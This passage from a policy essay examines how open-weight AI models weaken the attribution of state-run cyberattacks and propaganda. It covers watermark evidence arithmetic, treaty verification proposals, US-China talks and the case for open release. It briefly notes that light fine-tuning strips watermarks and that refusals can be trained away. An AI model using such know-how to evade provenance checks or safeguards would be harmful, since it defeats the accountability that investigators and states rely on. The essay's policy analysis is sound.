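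| Limit the release of weights | A covered model appears online or in another group's hands | The file, upload records, lineage tests | None for a public release, high for a secret transfer |

Of the rules an international agreement could set, limits on training depend least on outputs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors' approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

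Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of 100 could reach the upper threshold in about four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 such chips but may struggle to find those with fewer than 100. Better attribution of texts would do little to fix this serious weakness.

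The wording of a ban on certain uses affects what a victim must prove. If a treaty banned every cyberattack on a power grid, the victim would have to identify the attacker but not the model, since an attack by human experts would also break the treaty. If it banned only attacks by autonomous AI, the victim would also have to prove that an AI made the decisions. In both cases, the victim may start with only the attacker's code or commands, and if the attacker self-hosted the model, there would be no provider logs to match them against.

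A duty to police one's own territory avoids much of this problem. The victim sends the other government the address of a server and asks it to act. If that government does nothing, it has broken its promise, regardless of which model is on the server or who put it there. The International Tracing Instrument sets up a similar exchange for guns, though it lets states refuse to answer on security grounds.

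A public release of weights is easy to prove because anyone can download the file and compare it with the developer's other models. A secret transfer is harder to prove. If a state gave an unreleased model to a militia, the text the militia generated with it might be the only sign of the transfer. A watermark in that text would be unusually strong evidence because so few people could have used the model.

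### Found and missing marks

Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a certain state ran a propaganda campaign, which means odds of 1 to 9. The state has a model that nobody else can use and that watermarks everything it writes. The detector catches 99% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of others. The strength of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the finding is if the state is responsible, divided by how probable it is if the state is not:

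$$\text{mark found: } \frac{0.99}{0.01} = 99 \qquad\qquad \text{mark missing: } \frac{0.01}{0.99} = \frac{1}{99}$$

Multiplying the odds by 99 gives 99 to 9, or a probability of about 92%. Dividing them by 99 gives 1 to 891, or about 0.1%. The test seems equally good at clearing and incriminating the state.

But a missing mark clears the state only if it had no unmarked model to use instead. Let $u$ be the chance that the state, if it ran the campaign, used an unmarked model. The two ratios become

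$$\text{found: } \frac{0.99(1-u) + 0.01u}{0.01} \qquad\qquad \text{missing: } \frac{0.01(1-u) + 0.99u}{0.99}$$

| Chance that a guilty state used an unmarked model | Probability of guilt if the mark is found | Probability of guilt if the mark is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 91% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 55% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Anyone can download an unmarked open-weight model, so the first row of the table no longer describes any state. A careful state belongs near the bottom, where investigators learn almost nothing from a missing mark.

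Finding a mark also loses most of its value as evidence if other people can use the marked model, much as a match with a popular base model does. Suppose the mark is in an open-weight release that the suspected state always uses and that any other culprit would have had a 30% chance of using. The likelihood ratio then falls from 99 to about 3.3, and finding the mark raises the probability of guilt only from 10% to about 27%. A rival could also use the marked model to frame the state.

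### How the attributable share falls

Nobody knows what share of AI operations investigators can attribute, so the following rates are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose investigators identify the operator in 60% of operations that use a hosted model, helped by provider logs, and in 10% of self-hosted ones, through servers, payments and mistakes. If a share $s$ of operations is self-hosted, the share they can attribute is

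$$A = 0.6(1-s) + 0.1s = 0.6 - 0.5s$$

This is 55% when a tenth of operations self-host, 35% when half do and 15% when nine-tenths do.

The average attribution rate doesn't show which operators have moved to self-hosting. Suppose that careful operators, such as intelligence services, run 20 of 100 operations, careless ones run the other 80, and 20 of the 100 then move to self-hosting. Investigators can still attribute half of all operations whether those 20 are a random mix or exactly the careful ones. But they can attribute 10 of the 20 careful operations in the first case and only 2 in the second. This difference matters because an agreement between states is mainly about the careful operators.

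Careful operators are likely to be the first to leave hosted models. They have the most to lose from exposure, can pay for hardware and staff, and can read the threat reports in which AI companies explain how they caught other people. If these operators were also harder to trace while they used hosted models, the companies' success rate at tracing operators would improve after they left, even though the companies could no longer see the most serious operations.

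A lower chance of attribution also weakens deterrence. Suppose a state expects to gain $G$ from an operation and to lose $L$ if others prove that it was responsible, which happens with probability $p$. The threat of that loss deters the state only if $pL > G$. If $p$ is 60%, the loss has to exceed about 1.7 times the gain. If $p$ is 10%, it has to exceed ten times the gain, and other states may be unwilling to impose a penalty that large.

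In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a pessimistic case in which the signatories cannot switch off one another's AI development. A state's main reason to comply is then that a violation would damage its reputation. Finke is discussing a cap on training, which other states can check by watching chips and data centres. But a state that violates a ban on covert influence without being identified suffers no such damage to its reputation.

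### States that have their own models

The United States and China, the states that matter most to these agreements, could avoid a provider's logs without using open weights. Both have developers that can train strong models, and either government could run one on its own computers and keep the records secret. Either could also modify an existing model to disguise its style.

For such states, the main effect of open weights is to add other plausible suspects. Suppose only five organisations in the world could have carried out an attack, and investigators consider them equally likely. They then find server evidence that is 20 times as probable if one particular state did it. The probability that the state was responsible rises from 20% to 83%. If an open release raises the number of capable organisations to 50, the same evidence brings the probability to only 29%. The state can also point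 to the other 49 in its denial.

Suspects are not equally likely, and motive can shorten the list of them again. A criminal gang has little reason to switch off a neighbouring country's power grid without asking for money. The list was always long for propaganda, so open weights lengthen it less than they do for advanced cyberattacks. Open weights give a state with no strong AI developer of its own the ability to carry out these operations, as well as cover for them.

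### How proposed agreements treat open weights

Researchers who design ways to check agreements on AI have mostly concentrated on large data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that monitoring inference (the running of finished models) is critical to many policy goals. This is difficult because inspectors have to know about every copy in use. Scher and Thiergart find it promising to keep the weights inside a data centre and watch that data centre closely, but this becomes impossible once the developer has published the weights. They also suggest building models that refuse to help violate agreements, but someone who has the weights can train the refusal away.

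In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. These are security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues exclude smaller uses of the leading models, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary people's computers, but acknowledge that smaller uses may also be dangerous.

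According to Baker and colleagues, only the first two methods might work for small uses. Few people need to know about a small operation, so whistleblowers and interviews are unreliable, and its power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Even the first two methods would work only if the model stayed contained, for example with encrypted weights that only monitored chips can unlock. An open-weight model is no longer contained once it is released. Testing a country's public AI products would not help, because they would not include a disinformation farm or a system for cyberattacks.

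The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with open weights more directly. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and accept that states cannot stop people from using those whose weights are public. But they think states can prevent large modifications, so the draft bans using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

The modifications that defeat attribution take far less computation. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text weakened every watermark. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the same fine-tuning would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 7 billion parameters. Even for Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, it would take at most 10²¹, which is a hundredth of the proposed limit and a tenth of the level at which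 inspectors would have to approve it.

The draft's rule on chips would cover some self-hosting, because it also applies to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so anyone running the model entirely on accelerators would have to do so in a declared facility. But the inspectors there would be looking for forbidden training, and the draft allows people to keep using existing models, so a propaganda campaign could pass inspection. The inspectors would never learn of a smaller model running on a gaming card.

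Scher and colleagues recognise that controls on training are enough only while no existing model can cause a catastrophe just by running. If one could, they write, states would also have to control inference, using more invasive methods. Their concern is human extinction, but the same reasoning applies to lesser harms. Now that people can download a model that builds browser exploits, a treaty against AI cyberattacks cannot rely on training limits alone.

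Other proposals leave the gap open or try to prevent it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorised development and leaves detecting forbidden uses to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures to limit the spread of models, including restricting open release, making models run only on particular hardware, and making them resist fine-tuning. All of these must be in place before the weights are public.

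*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a comparison with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet-designed missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. Their warheads differed, so inspectors had something physical to measure. Two copies of the same Qwen release are identical, so inspectors would have to examine how each owner uses the model.

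### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but not yet about inspections. They agreed to a new round of talks at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) and had held the first one by late September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

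On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which commit the two sides to exchanging views on risks and benefits. In November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun and that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents.

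Such a channel can be useful without attribution from outputs. One government could describe an intrusion and ask whether the other recognises it, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face found the source of the July break-in by comparing records. This works for accidents and for attacks by criminals whom both governments want to stop, but a government that ordered an attack can deny knowing about it.

Neither the US nor China seems close to giving up open weights. In July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including both, signed a statement supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

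### China's draft export controls

China has since proposed its own export limits. On 16 October it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned or restricted exports. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the ban would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

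China's draft export controls distinguish between transferring a model and providing access to it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when somebody deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign customers use it through a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Some transfers have needed advance registration since the day the draft was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

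Under the exemption, the draft would not affect the copies of Qwen, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that people already have. The draft's effect on future models depends on the final list and on how freely officials grant licences. If it led some developers to offer hosted access instead of releasing weights, these Chinese companies would again hold logs of foreign use, and Beijing would gain more from those logs than investigators elsewhere would.

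### The case for open release

Limits on releasing weights would preserve some attribution, but the harm would fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) emphasises access. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries have regions that offer the graphics processors AI relies on. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large clusters of these chips, and China has about 15%. Most other countries must choose between sending their data to a foreign company and adapting a model that somebody else has published.

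Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards smuggled chips, offshore companies and unofficial tools, where authorities see even less. The evidence for this is indirect. It includes a US case about $160 million worth of smuggled chips, which shows that people evade hardware controls. It also includes a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools, but this is mostly about services that keep logs. Neither shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights.

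As an alternative, Gomes proposes combining open weights with chips that can prove what they are running, overseen by an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. This would create evidence that doesn't depend on outputs. Gomes acknowledges that replacing the chips people already own would take years, and that the system could let governments watch lawful private use.

The argument from defence is that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group a rate $\lambda$ at which it finds an adequate substitute. If $q$ is how useful the model is to a group, an open release adds this much to the group's expected ability after time $t$:

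$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

In the baseline example, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. Without the release, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have found a substitute after one year. The release therefore adds $0.39q$ for attackers and $0.50q$ for defenders, so defenders gain more if the model is equally useful to both.

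That calculation leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the ability and so gain nearly all of $q$. They also lengthen the list of suspects. Commey includes them in the full comparison, along with the permanent harm from weights that nobody can recall. Each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions, so the model helps identify what to measure but can't determine whether to publish.

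One of those policies is a compromise in which selected defenders get the model first and everyone else gets it after a delay $\tau$. During the delay, the developer can keep logs. If defenders finish their preparations at rate $\mu$, and attackers find substitutes at rate $\lambda_S$, the chance that defenders finish before both the attackers and the public release is

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

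Suppose defenders need three months on average, so $\mu$ is 4 a year, and attackers' rate is 0.95 a year. A two-week delay, about as long as Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, gives defenders a 14% chance of finishing before the release and ahead of attackers. A six-month delay raises it to 74%. States could make such a delay part of an agreement, and a breach would be easy to prove because the release is public.

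### The points in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values. Someone who cares most about poorer countries' independence may accept more anonymous misuse than someone who cares most about deterring attacks, even if the two agree on every fact. Evidence could change minds on several other points.

| Point in dispute | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| How many serious operations already self-host | Seized computers, leaked documents and defectors' accounts, since provider reports cover only hosted use |
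| Whether careful operators still leave enough traces | A check of operations that leaks exposed, to see how many investigators had already traced |
| Whether watermarks in weights can last | A large, marked open release that outsiders test after users have fine-tuned and merged it |
| How long attackers need closed models | The date when a model on ordinary hardware can carry out the specific misuse that a treaty bans |
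| Whether accusations need to name the model | Cases in which governments persuaded their allies with servers, payments and intelligence alone, or failed to |
| Whether open release helps defenders more | How soon each group finds substitutes, how many new attackers appear, and how quickly defenders fix flaws |
| Whether rivals would accept checks on inference | A trial in which two states monitor each other's data centres without exposing secrets |
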